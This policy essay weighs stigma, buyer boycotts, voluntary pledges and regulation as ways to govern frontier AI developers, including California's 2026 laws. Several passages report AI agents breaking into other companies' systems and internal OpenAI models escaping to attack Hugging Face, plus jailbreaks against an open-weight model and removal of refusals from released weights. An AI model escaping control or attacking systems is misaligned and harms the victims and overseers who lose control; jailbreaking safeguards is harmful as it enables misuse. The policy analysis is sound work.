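Some campaigners want people to regard building frontier AI as shameful. Developers need researchers who are scarce, and many of these researchers care what their friends think of them. If half of the best candidates turned down interviews, a developer would have to pay more or hire less able people. Stigma could also make it easier for politicians to support strict laws, because the industry would already have lost respect.

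The most serious objection is that stigma would mainly drive out cautious people, because those who already care about a danger are probably the most sensitive to accusations that they are contributing to it. As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer has 1,000 researchers, of whom 200 worry a great deal about catastrophe. If stigma leads 30% of the worried researchers and 5% of the others to leave, the developer loses only 10% of its researchers but 30% of those most likely to object to a dangerous release. Something similar happened with executions in some American states, where doctors refused on ethical grounds to take part and people with less training replaced them.

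The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a related reason when he joined Anthropic in November 2025. He wrote that no company, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, but he thought he could help by working there. His argument is plausible for someone who can influence how a model behaves, but much weaker for an engineer who mainly makes training faster. Almost anyone at an AI developer can find a way to describe their work as good for safety.

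Supporters of stigma can also reply that cautious staff make a company look respectable. If they all left and said why, investors and politicians might take the danger more seriously. But staff who leave can no longer see what the company is doing.

Stigma may also encourage secrecy. He Jiankui knew that other scientists would object, and he told the public only after the twins were born. A developer that expected outrage could keep its most capable models for internal use and publish less about them. That would weaken the outside scrutiny that both norms and laws depend on.

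Campaigners could avoid some of these problems by condemning particular acts instead of everyone who works for a developer. Colleagues might shun a manager who hid a failed safety test or released a model without the promised evaluation, but still respect the researchers who ran the test. Safety staff would then have a reason to stay and to speak up. But such a norm works only if people learn of the act, and the researchers who know about it may risk their jobs by talking.

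## Does private pressure replace regulation or prepare it?

Boycotts, contract terms and pledges can affect public demand for a law as well as a developer's behavior. The replacement hypothesis is that private measures reduce demand for regulation because the problem seems to be under control, which is known as crowding out. The preparation hypothesis is that they make a law easier to pass by showing that a rule is workable and lowering the cost of complying with it. Companies that already comply may also want the rule to bind their rivals.

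Suppose every leading developer promised to let outside experts test its models before launch. If private pressure replaces regulation, voters and legislators would lose interest in bills that require such tests. If it prepares the way for regulation, legislators would write the promise into law, pointing out that companies already keep it, with support from some of those companies.

### How companies can forestall a stricter law

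Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, set out the logic of replacement in a model of pollution control with three stages:

1. Companies choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily.
2. The public sees what they have done and decides whether to organise and lobby for a stricter rule. If it does, both sides spend money on influencing the government.
3. Companies produce and sell their goods under whatever limits result.

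Total pollution control is

Z = Z_V + Z_M(M, L)

where Z_V is the voluntary part and Z_M the part the law requires. Z_M rises with M, the public's spending on lobbying, and falls with L, the companies' spending. People who want a stricter rule must also pay to get organised in the first place, by learning about the problem, finding one another and agreeing on what to ask for. Companies can take advantage of this by doing just enough voluntarily that a campaign is no longer worth its cost.

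A simplified version with invented numbers shows how. Suppose a law would be worth $100 million to the public and a successful campaign for it would cost $40 million, leaving a net gain of $60 million. If companies first take voluntary precautions worth $65 million to the public, the law would add only $35 million, which is less than the campaign would cost. The campaign then doesn't happen, and the companies avoid the stricter part of the law.

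Companies can forestall a law this way only when organising a campaign for it is moderately expensive. If the campaign would cost $120 million, nobody will start one, so companies have no reason to offer precautions. If it would cost $5 million, they would have to offer precautions worth more than $95 million, almost as much as the law itself, and may prefer to risk the law being passed. Companies can forestall a law in more situations when they act together, because no company then has to worry that its competitors will leave it to take the precautions alone.

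Maxwell and his co-authors tested the idea on 17 toxic chemicals that American law did not restrict at the time. Emissions fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, and were lower in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, which the researchers used as a measure of the threat of regulation. That threat applied to all chemical companies, which may help explain why King and Lenox found large cuts across the industry but no benefit from joining the Responsible Care programme. Maxwell and his co-authors also cite a report that Union Carbide, the company responsible for the Bhopal plant, had used the programme as a reason to refuse stricter practices.

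They don't think forestalling a law is necessarily bad for the public. In the example, the public gets $65 million of benefits instead of $60 million, and nobody spends anything on lobbying. They prove that, under certain assumptions about how lobbying works, both sides do better this way than by fighting, although pollution may end up further from the level best for society.

That conclusion is much less reassuring for AI, because the model assumes that the public can see the voluntary precautions and that companies can't take them back. Outsiders can't check most of what developers do to protect model weights, and Anthropic made a promise to pause but dropped it less than three years later. If the $65 million of precautions could disappear once the campaign disbanded, the public would have made a bad bargain.

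*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models a firm, activists and a government regulator. When the regulator can act, the firm restrains itself to prevent regulation, while activists start and continue boycotts to make regulation more likely. A boycott like QuitGPT may therefore be worthwhile even if it costs the company almost nothing, provided it gets legislators' attention.

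### Experiments on crowding out

In experiments for *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) told voters, environmental activists and government officials about companies' voluntary environmental programmes and measured how much regulation each group still wanted. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

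People's own good deeds can have a similar effect. After the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, the Japanese government encouraged households to save electricity. About four years later, the political scientist Seth Werfel surveyed some 12,000 people in Japan. Half filled in a checklist of the energy-saving steps they had taken. The rest either read about the campaign without a checklist or read nothing about it, according to Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions*. Those who filled in the checklist were about 13% less likely to support a higher carbon tax.

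Werfel reported in *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (2017) that the effect was larger among people who had taken more steps. They also considered individual action more important relative to government regulation, and energy less important as a national issue. Stanford University (2017) reported that a checklist with one very easy action made no difference, but that people who ticked a box saying recycling was important were 15% less likely to support the tax. That result was strongest among those who said they cared most about the environment. Werfel cautioned against applying it to committed environmentalists, who spend much of their time asking the government to act.

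Other researchers tested whether a mild policy could weaken support for a strong one. In six experiments, published in 2019, they asked people about a carbon tax, usually alongside a plan to sign households up for renewable electricity unless they opted out. In the first experiment, 70% supported the tax when it was the only option, but only 55% did when they could also choose the electricity plan. The effect also appeared among 641 graduates of a public policy school, more than half of whom had held jobs that influenced policy. Their support for the tax was 76% when it was presented first and 59% when the electricity plan was presented first.

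When the alternative was an unrelated plan to enrol workers in a pension, support for the carbon tax stayed at about 44%, so people weren't just reluctant to adopt two policies at once.

The final experiment, with 757 participants, tested whether better information could remove the effect:

| What participants considered first | Support for the carbon tax |
|---|---|
| The tax | 70% |
| The electricity plan | 60% |
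| The plan, with an explanation of how little it would cut emissions | 72% |
| The plan, with a note that the tax could pay for cuts in other taxes | 73% |

The ten-point fall in this experiment could have been chance, but telling people how little the plan would achieve clearly raised support for the tax without making them like the plan any less. Campaigners who win a promise from a developer could therefore announce what the promise leaves out. For example, they could welcome a new safety policy and say in the same press release that nobody outside the company can check whether its staff follow it.

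Crowding out doesn't always appear. Landcare Research's *Crowding out* reports it in a New Zealand survey of 1,846 people with small rural properties. But *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions* (Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues, 2025) found no sign of it in two experiments with more than 1,200 people in Iran and Australia. In the second experiment, some participants rated eight changes in personal behaviour, others rated eight government policies, and a control group took a science quiz. Afterwards, all three groups were about equally willing to support government action.

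Who pays for the policy may explain some of the disagreement. In *Moderating spillover*, Sparkman and colleagues found that thinking about one's own sustainable behaviour rarely reduced support for climate policy, and only when the policy's costs seemed to fall on individuals instead of industry. The costs of rules on frontier developers initially fall on companies, so someone who has cancelled ChatGPT has less reason to feel that they have done their share and would have to do more under a new law.

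Companies' voluntary measures can increase support for a law. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (2019) reports two studies of practices such as sustainable forestry and selling cage-free eggs. Hearing that companies had changed their practices could make people more willing to support laws requiring the change, depending on their politics. People may take a company's announcement as a sign that there is a problem worth regulating.

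The experiments by Malhotra and colleagues come closest to the situation in AI, because they concern promises by companies and include the officials who would write the rules. They suggest that a joint promise by the whole industry, like the Seoul commitments of 2024, is more likely than a boycott of one company to displace a law. But the public doesn't seem ready to leave AI to the companies. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a seven-country experiment in which people on average preferred governments to private bodies as the authority over AI. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by technology firms, and people in India and South Africa had no clear preference.

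### Laws that followed the market

American regulators were slow to act against CFC sprays. According to NJIT's chronology, the Consumer Product Safety Commission rejected an environmental group's request for action in July 1975, a month after Johnson Wax announced it would stop using CFCs. The commission said there was too little evidence of harm to the ozone layer. The National Academy of Sciences confirmed the danger in 1976 but recommended postponing regulation. Federal agencies went ahead anyway, and in March 1978 the commission and two other agencies ordered a phase-out.

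By then many companies had found substitutes that worked, so the agencies could be confident that a ban would not cause shortages. When it took effect, the EPA told consumers that they might not notice any difference in their favourite sprays. This is what the preparation hypothesis predicts, though the scientific evidence had also become stronger.

The ban cut the use of CFCs in aerosols by about 95%, according to the Federal Register (1993). If that cut is measured from the 511 million pounds released in 1973, more than half of it still came after 1977, the last full year before the ban. The companies that had already switched showed that the rule was workable, and the rule then required the others to follow.

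Private pressure that prepared the way for regulation in one market did not quickly lead to rules in others. Companies could still use CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners, and the Montreal Protocol of September 1987 set the first international limits on producing them. The United States and 22 other countries agreed to halve production and imports of certain CFCs by 1998, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993).

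With bisphenol A (BPA), regulation came after the market had moved completely. Manufacturers used this chemical to make the hard, clear plastic of baby bottles and toddlers' cups until parents began to worry that it could interfere with hormones. The manufacturers said publicly that they had dropped it in response to consumer preference (Healio, 2012). In July 2012 the FDA withdrew its permission to use BPA-based plastic in these products on the grounds that the uses "have been abandoned" (FDA's *Indirect Food Additives*, 2012).

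The chemical industry itself had asked for this rule. The American Chemistry Council, the trade association that, under an earlier name, had created Responsible Care, petitioned the FDA because it thought several states' recent bans on BPA in bottles and cups had left people confused about whether the products still contained it. Manufacturers had stopped using BPA in these products several years before, according to Product Safety Letter. A federal ban therefore cost the industry nothing and helped it end an argument that was bad for business.

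The FDA therefore did not have to decide whether BPA was dangerous. Simpson (2012), in *FDA Takes Baby Step Toward Protecting the Public from BPA*, criticised the agency for relying on the industry's abandonment of BPA despite continuing concerns about its health effects. In 2013 the FDA ended the use of BPA-based coatings in infant formula packaging for the same reason. Neither rule covered products in which companies still wanted to use BPA, such as the linings of many other food cans. Such rules stop companies from returning to a practice they have abandoned, but they don't immediately make anyone safer.

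The first American laws on frontier AI resemble the BPA rule in this respect. SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, as most of them had already promised to do in Seoul. This made the law easy to comply with, but it still stops developers from quietly abandoning their frameworks. A law that required safety tests or security measures that leading developers had not yet adopted would be more like the aerosol ban, and harder to pass.

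### California's sequence in 2026

California's measures became much more demanding during 2026:

| Date | Measure | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 30 March | Executive Order N-5-26 | Tells officials to propose conditions for companies that sell AI to the state |
| 9 September | SB 813 | Creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models for risk |
| 9 September | AB 1405 | Sets up a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence |
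| 18 September | Executive Order N-9-26 | Sets deadlines for carrying out both laws and asks for advice on stricter ones |
| 18 November | Recommendations to the governor | Propose mandatory standards, shutdown powers and limits on self-improving AI |

Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 together (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). The two laws will take time to have any effect. His September order gives officials until May 2027 to publish the criteria for approving the assessment organisations, and until December 2027 to complete the first steps under AB 1405.

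The order also asked for advice on four possible changes to the law. The state could require large developers to have independent assessors working inside their laboratories, or to have their safety frameworks and risk assessments independently verified. It could require a tested "kill switch" for frontier models. It could also require companies to report more cases of loss of control.

According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency recommended that California, not the companies, set minimum safety standards, with independent testing during training and before and after release. Under the recommendations, the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.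 The September order that the agency was answering had mentioned neither state-set standards nor a cap on self-improvement.

Gillian Hadfield, whose *Regulatory Markets* proposed licensed private regulators, was one of the four outside experts who advised the agency. SB 813's independent organisations are similar in some ways to those regulators, but the November proposals leave the minimum standards to the state. The proposals are still only recommendations, and most would need the legislature's approval.

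### What drove California's change of course

The first reason Governor Newsom gave for N-9-26, California's order of 18 September, was the incidents of 2026. He wrote that they had led many Americans, and some leaders of AI companies, to call for slower development and stricter regulation. He also blamed Congress for failing to act. Newsom opposes President Trump and has a political reason to emphasise federal inaction, so his explanation needs some support from other sources.

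In 2026 Governor Newsom asked his officials how to require the shutdown capability, or kill switch, that he had rejected two years earlier by vetoing SB 1047. Between the veto and this request, AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. Models had also become far more capable, so the incidents probably don't fully explain his change of position.

The incidents explain the two September laws less well. Legislators introduced both bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, in early 2025, more than a year before the agent's break-in at Hugging Face. The incidents may have made the bills easier to pass, but they can't be why legislators wrote them.

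Consumer pressure seems to have mattered less. QuitGPT and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic were at their height in late February and March, and Newsom responded in March with a purchasing order on illegal content, bias and civil rights. He turned to kill switches and loss of control only after the incidents. His September order mentions the March one only in a list of California's achievements, and none of its four questions builds on the state's purchasing conditions. The order of events is therefore weak evidence that the purchasing order prepared the way for stricter laws. Wider public concern, which opinion polls also recorded, probably made those laws more attractive to a politician.

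Developers' voluntary practices had a more direct influence. California can ask for independent verification of safety frameworks because companies already write these frameworks. It can expect to find assessors because organisations such as METR have been testing models and comparing companies' policies for years.

Voluntary action can also lead to a law by failing publicly, and the weaknesses of those practices helped prepare for regulation in this way. Companies chose their own standards and then relaxed them, and the main proposal in November was to take that choice away. In the aerosol and BPA cases, by contrast, regulators copied what the better companies were doing.

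The US federal government has a voluntary testing framework and no comprehensive AI law, which fits the view that private pressure replaces regulation better than the view that it prepares the way for it. However, the Trump administration opposed strict regulation before any company agreed to the tests, so the framework may be a result of that opposition rather than a cause of congressional delay.

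### Data centres and the proposed ban on superintelligence

On 3 November 2026, voters had a chance to restrict the AI industry directly. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on data centres in ten states, and voters sided against the industry in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reported that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota.

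The industry's poor results in local votes on data centers suggest that the boycotts, pledges and safety policies of the previous two years had not satisfied the public. But the votes are only indirect evidence about AI safety, because opponents mostly complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, which no company's safety policy had promised to address. A developer that loses a site can also look for another town, so the votes may raise the cost of computing power without changing how anyone tests a model.

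The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act targets the most extreme risks. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026, eleven months after the Statement on Superintelligence called for a prohibition. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

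The statement may have helped by showing Sanders and Casar that a prohibition had supporters from Bannon to Rice. But *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026) argues that the bill's definition of superintelligence would cover existing systems. If so, the bill would restrict developers and their customers far more than the statement's signatories had asked for.

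In November Casar named a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, as a priority for the next Congress, and California's officials proposed their cap on it the same month. A rule about one way of developing AI could be easier to define than a ban on superintelligence. But developers already use AI for a growing share of their research, and Anthropic's plans depend on doing so. Legislators would be asking companies to give up something valuable, with no market in substitutes to show that they could manage without it.

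### Anthropic's draft bill

A company that can no longer prevent a law can still try to influence what the law requires. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates complained it was weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, outside evaluators would not need a licence, and the government would have to convince a court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking it. The bill would also override some state laws.

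The critics have good reason to worry about the court requirement. Evidence that a model is dangerous is often uncertain until someone has misused it, and a government that had to prove an imminent catastrophe might be unable to act on a failed safety test. But the requirement has a legitimate purpose, because officials can use their powers to punish a company they disagree with, as the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic earlier in the year showed, and a court can stop them. Legislators could keep much of this protection by letting the government block a model temporarily and giving the developer a quick hearing.

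The override could matter even more. If California adopted the mandatory standards its officials have proposed and Congress then replaced them with a weaker law, developers would have fewer duties than if Congress had done nothing. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite that wording.

The draft doesn't fit the simplest version of replacement, in which companies offer voluntary measures to prevent any law. A developer that already pays for safety testing may sincerely want its competitors to face the same costs. It may also want a national law soon, before several states pass stricter ones. Maxwell and colleagues' model helps explain the timing. People learned about the danger from the incidents of 2026 without campaigners having to inform them, which made it easier to organise for a strict law and less likely that voluntary promises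 would prevent one.

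## Which AI risks each lever can reach

Customers, critics and regulators can each influence some of a developer's decisions but not others. The table compares them on five points.

| | Buyers' pressure | Social norms | Supply-side rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct can change | Sellers who want the buyer's money | People who care what colleagues or the public think | Every developer that the law covers and the state can punish |
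| How fast | Days for a boycott, months for a new contract clause | Days after a scandal, decades for some norms | Often a year or more |
| Who can check compliance | The buyer, for whatever it can test or audit | Anyone, for public acts; only staff for the rest | Inspectors, if they have access and skill |
| Cost of a breach | A lost contract, often under 1% of revenue | Lost standing and some departures | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover in the EU, $1 million per violation in California |
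| How the restraint ends | The buyer drops the condition | People stop expecting others to comply | Legislators repeal the law, or a court or Congress overrides it |

Private restraints are usually easier to undo than laws, but some last. Anthropic's promise to pause lasted less than three years, while the soy traders' agreement lasted almost twenty because nearly all of them had joined and could see who broke it.

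Losing customers can also cost a developer more than a fine. OpenAI sells about $50 billion a year, so losing 0.002% of a year's revenue would cost it as much as the maximum fine for one violation of California's SB 53. The law therefore probably influences large developers more through what it makes them publish than through its fines.

How much each lever can achieve also depends on the risk:

| Risk | Buyers' pressure | Social norms | Supply-side rules |
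|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty chatbot harms its users | Strong for faults that users notice, because they can leave | Moderate, because press coverage can embarrass the company | Strong under consumer and liability law, but most frontier laws cover only catastrophes |
| A model helps a stranger attack others | Weak, because the victims usually aren't customers | Moderate, because a developer can hold a model back but its rivals may not | Strong for developers within the state's power, because all of them must take the same precautions |
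| A company uses a dangerous model only internally | Very weak, because nobody is buying the model | Moderate, because staff can see the danger and object | Potentially strong, if the law covers internal use and inspectors can get in |
| A foreign developer releases a dangerous open-weight model | Weak, because an attacker needs no seller | Weak, because the developer answers to a different public | Weak after release, because nobody can recall the copies |

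### A chatbot that harms its users

Customers have the most influence over this risk because they are the people it harms. But they notice some faults much more easily than others. A customer soon finds out that a chatbot was wrong about a refund, while many GPT-4o users liked being flattered and campaigned to keep the model.

Individual users also can't see how common a rare fault is. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation in a million, and each of its billion users has 500 conversations a year (invented numbers). Each user has a 0.05% chance of getting such advice in a year, but the chatbot gives it 500,000 times a year. The developer could find the pattern in its records, and a regulator could find it if doctors and users reported cases to one place. Reporting rules can therefore reveal faults that customers miss, but the thresholds in the American frontier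 laws are too high to cover an injury to one person.

### A model that helps a stranger attack others

Safeguards against misuse often make a product slightly worse for honest customers. A filter that stops criminals from writing malicious code will also block some requests from security engineers, who will complain. The people it protects never find out that it worked, so the developer mostly hears from customers who want a weaker filter.

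Banks and hospitals have a reason to want strong filters, since criminals may attack them. But like a government, they gain little from one careful supplier if attackers can use another company's model. A bank's cyber insurer can't demand a filter, because its contract is with the bank, not the developer.

A developer may hold back a dangerous model without any law requiring it. Anthropic gave selected security teams early access to Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). About five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the paper reported that an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai also had strong abilities of this kind. Anthropic's restraint gave defenders time to fix their software, but it couldn't keep attackers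 from getting the capability for long. A US law could require the same restraint of every developer in the country, but not of Z.ai.

### A model used only inside the company

*Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was still testing the models internally, so no customer could have refused to buy them.

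AI companies may start keeping more of their best models to themselves. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warned that they might release less to the public to gain a competitive advantage. Safety has since become another reason. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources said people inside and outside the companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, or even whether to train new ones.

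Keeping a model private stops customers from misusing it, but the model could still escape or be stolen. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that, according to the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning, developers have often not applied safeguards to the models they use internally.

Pressure that concerns only releases could make this problem worse. Suppose customers insist that outside experts test every model before launch. A developer that expects a model to fail could cancel the launch and use the model to help design its successor. The dangerous model would stay off the market, but the company would still be running it. A law that covers only releases has the same gap, and Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must also cover risky internal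 uses.

Some existing rules cover developers' internal use of their models. SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and send the state quarterly summaries. The EU's code of practice calls on developers to describe how a model has been used to develop or evaluate other models. But neither specifies what information about internal use a developer must disclose, according to Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* They suggest disclosing, for example, how long models work without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Under their proposal, the public would see summaries, while regulators and trusted evaluators would get the sensitive details. Americans for Responsible Innovation has also proposed that companies disclose how they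 use AI to develop new models, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*.

It is less clear whether the EU's AI Act covers a model that its developer never releases. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) calls this one of the most challenging questions about the law. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) argues that companies can't assume such models are exempt.

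Outside inspection can find problems. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Publishing the findings is harder. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let the evaluators see confidential evidence but redacted most of what they had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say when they depended on redacted material.

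Anthropic said the redactions removed information that could help other developers move faster. This is a legitimate concern, because publishing a better training method could intensify the race. But the redactions also prevent customers from checking METR's reasoning, which a regulator with a legal right to the evidence could do.

In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton proposes restricting developers to publicly released models for their own research. Outsiders could then test the models that help build the next generation, and customers would regain some influence. However, a developer might release a dangerous model just so its researchers could use it, which would expose the public to misuse as well.

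### An open-weight model from another country

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about three to seven months, depending on what researchers measure. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

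The gap is wider for hacking. The research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). In July, the UK's AI Security Institute had found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). The two organisations tested different models in different ways, so their results don't show that the gap grew between July and October. Both compared open-weight models with released closed models, and Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same level earlier with private ones.

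Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model for hacking in Epoch AI's comparison. Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but government testers found similar weaknesses in the previous version, GLM-5.2. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed help with developing cyberattacks, and AISI said they hardly interfered with its tests. In another test, described in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 studied security fixes for Firefox that were public but had not yet reached users. It turned them into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

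Once a developer has released a model's weights, it can't monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. AISI adds that people with the weights can often remove the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. An attacker could therefore keep using GLM-5.3 even if every honest customer boycotted its developer, Z.ai. Many honest customers also have good reasons to choose an open-weight model. According to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the model scored 55 on one index in October, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5, at half the price.

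American rules have little effect on these models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary review doesn't cover open-weight models. California can't send inspectors to a company in Beijing, and *Global AI Governance*, by Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, argues that only a handful of governments can effectively enforce their digital rules abroad. The Chinese government could require its developers to test models before release, so an agreement with China would probably achieve more than any American boycott or statute.

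Until then, governments and companies can use the gap to prepare. Suppose attackers get a free model with a dangerous new hacking ability six months after a closed model first shows it. A hospital that needs four months to fix its software will be ready, but one that needs nine will be exposed for three months. Open-weight models can also help defenders. The Next Web reported that Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, while defending itself against OpenAI's models. Barnett and Scher doubt that better defences are enough against biological weapons, which they think are much easier to make than to defend against.

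### The weaknesses of supply-side rules

Legislators may not know enough to write a good law when they need one. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write that acting early could entrench ineffective rules, while waiting could leave society exposed to serious risks. They defend SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later laws. That makes sense if those laws arrive in time, but AI can change a lot before a law takes effect. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, about a year before developers' duties begin. When those duties begin, an open-weight model that trails closed models by four months would match the closed models released about eight months after the signing.

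Regulators also need technical experts whom AI companies want to hire. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its authors has joined the California agency that receives incident reports under SB 53, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Hadfield and Clark warn that governments without enough expertise tend to leave detailed standards to industry bodies. Those bodies, which voters can't remove, then decide how much risk is acceptable.

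Lobbying and federal law can weaken rules further. A developer may lose billions if a launch is delayed, so it has more reason than most voters to track every amendment. Congress could also override state laws with a weaker national law, as critics feared Anthropic's draft bill would do.

### Where buyers can act without legislators

A hospital can ask for an independent test report in its next contract without waiting for Congress. States may also keep more freedom as buyers than as regulators. President Trump's December 2025 order asked officials to draft a federal law overriding state AI laws, but told them to exempt states' own purchasing and use of AI.

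Hacker and colleagues say that countries without a frontier developer can regulate the local businesses that build products on foreign models, and can pool their purchasing to bargain with developers. They are unsure whether pooling would work, and it looks difficult because the combined spending would probably be a small share of a developer's revenue. If ten national health services each spent $30 million a year with Anthropic, they would together provide about 0.4% of its annual revenue, based on its late-2026 rate.

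Such a group would do better to ask for something that requires little extra work from the developer, such as the safety documents it already prepares for the EU. Hacker and colleagues are more hopeful about international technical standards. National standards bodies usually have one vote each, so a small country has more influence over these standards than it would have over an American company by passing a law.

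### Tobacco, cocaine and fossil fuels

Governments have long debated whether to act on buyers or sellers of other harmful products. The World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, adopted in 2003, lists measures to reduce demand separately from measures to reduce supply. The demand measures include taxes, health warnings, smoke-free places and advertising bans. The supply list is shorter and covers smuggling, sales to minors and alternative livelihoods for tobacco farmers.

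The World Bank's *Curbing the Epidemic* (1999) explained the economic reasoning. If a government shuts down one tobacco supplier, another has an incentive to take its place. But a 10% price rise reduces demand for cigarettes by about 4% in rich countries and 8% in poorer ones. Most of these demand measures are laws, though, so their success doesn't show that smokers or AI customers could solve the problem without a government.

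The case for reducing demand is much weaker for AI misuse than for smoking. Less smoking means less disease, but a small fall in AI use wouldn't necessarily prevent any attacks. If a tax raised the price of AI by 10%, some students and small businesses would use it less, while a criminal spending $1,000 on AI for an attack would pay another $100. A frontier developer is also harder to replace than a cigarette maker, because a new company would need many thousands of advanced chips.

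Peter Rydell and Susan Everingham compared the costs of acting on supply and demand in RAND's *Controlling Cocaine* (1994). They estimated how much more the United States would have to spend each year to reduce cocaine consumption by 1%:

| Programme | Extra cost per year |
|---|---|
| Treating heavy users | $34 million |
| Domestic enforcement | $246 million |
| Seizing shipments on their way to the United States | $366 million |
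| Acting in the countries that produce cocaine | $783 million |

Enforcement was expensive because traffickers replaced what the authorities seized. In 1999 a committee of the US National Research Council judged the study's data and assumptions too weak to guide policy, so the exact ratios deserve little confidence.

AI has no close equivalent to drug treatment. Most users do no harm, and someone planning an attack won't join a programme to stop. The point about replacement applies even more strongly to open-weight models than to cocaine, because a new copy costs almost nothing. It applies much less to frontier training, which only a few companies can do.

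In *Cutting with both arms of the scissors*, Fergus Green and Richard Denniss (2018) argued that governments should limit the supply of fossil fuels, for example by refusing permission for new coal mines, in addition to reducing demand. Most climate policy had concentrated on demand, for instance by taxing carbon. Governments can monitor a few producers more cheaply than millions of users, and can prevent investments that would keep emissions high for decades. Green and Denniss also expected limits on supply to attract more public support.

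Green and Denniss's argument about monitoring applies well to frontier AI. Inspectors could visit all nine developers in the Safety Index, but they could never watch ChatGPT's billion users. The argument stops applying when a developer releases a model's weights, because every user can then become a supplier. Green and Denniss were also defending limits on production, whereas California's SB 53 doesn't limit which models a company may train, so their reasoning supports stricter rules than the state has now.

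### Combining the levers

Mandatory disclosure could give buyers the information they need to compare developers. Like the audit in the earlier example, it would make customers more likely to learn that a developer had skipped a test. The developer would then risk losing more customers by skipping one, even if the share willing to leave over it stayed the same. A law could require every developer to undergo the same outside tests and publish the results. It would have to specify the tests and limit redactions, or companies could publish only their best results.

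Buyers can extend a legal standard to places where the law doesn't apply. A bank in Brazil could refuse to sign a contract unless the developer promised to follow the EU's code of practice worldwide. A developer that already follows the code in Europe would have little reason to refuse, and the bank could sue if the developer broke its promise.

Customers can't see how a company trains and uses models that it keeps internal. Legislators could give safety staff more influence over both by extending SB 53's whistleblower protections to reports made to private evaluators such as METR. Researchers could then tell evaluators about a skipped test with less fear of losing their jobs, and inspectors would know which records to demand.

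Liability could give insurers a reason to care about harm to people who never bought the product. If victims of an AI-assisted attack could sue a developer that had left out a standard safeguard, the developer's insurer would want that safeguard included. But the insurer would have no financial reason to prevent losses above the policy limit, so regulators would still have to deal with the largest catastrophes.

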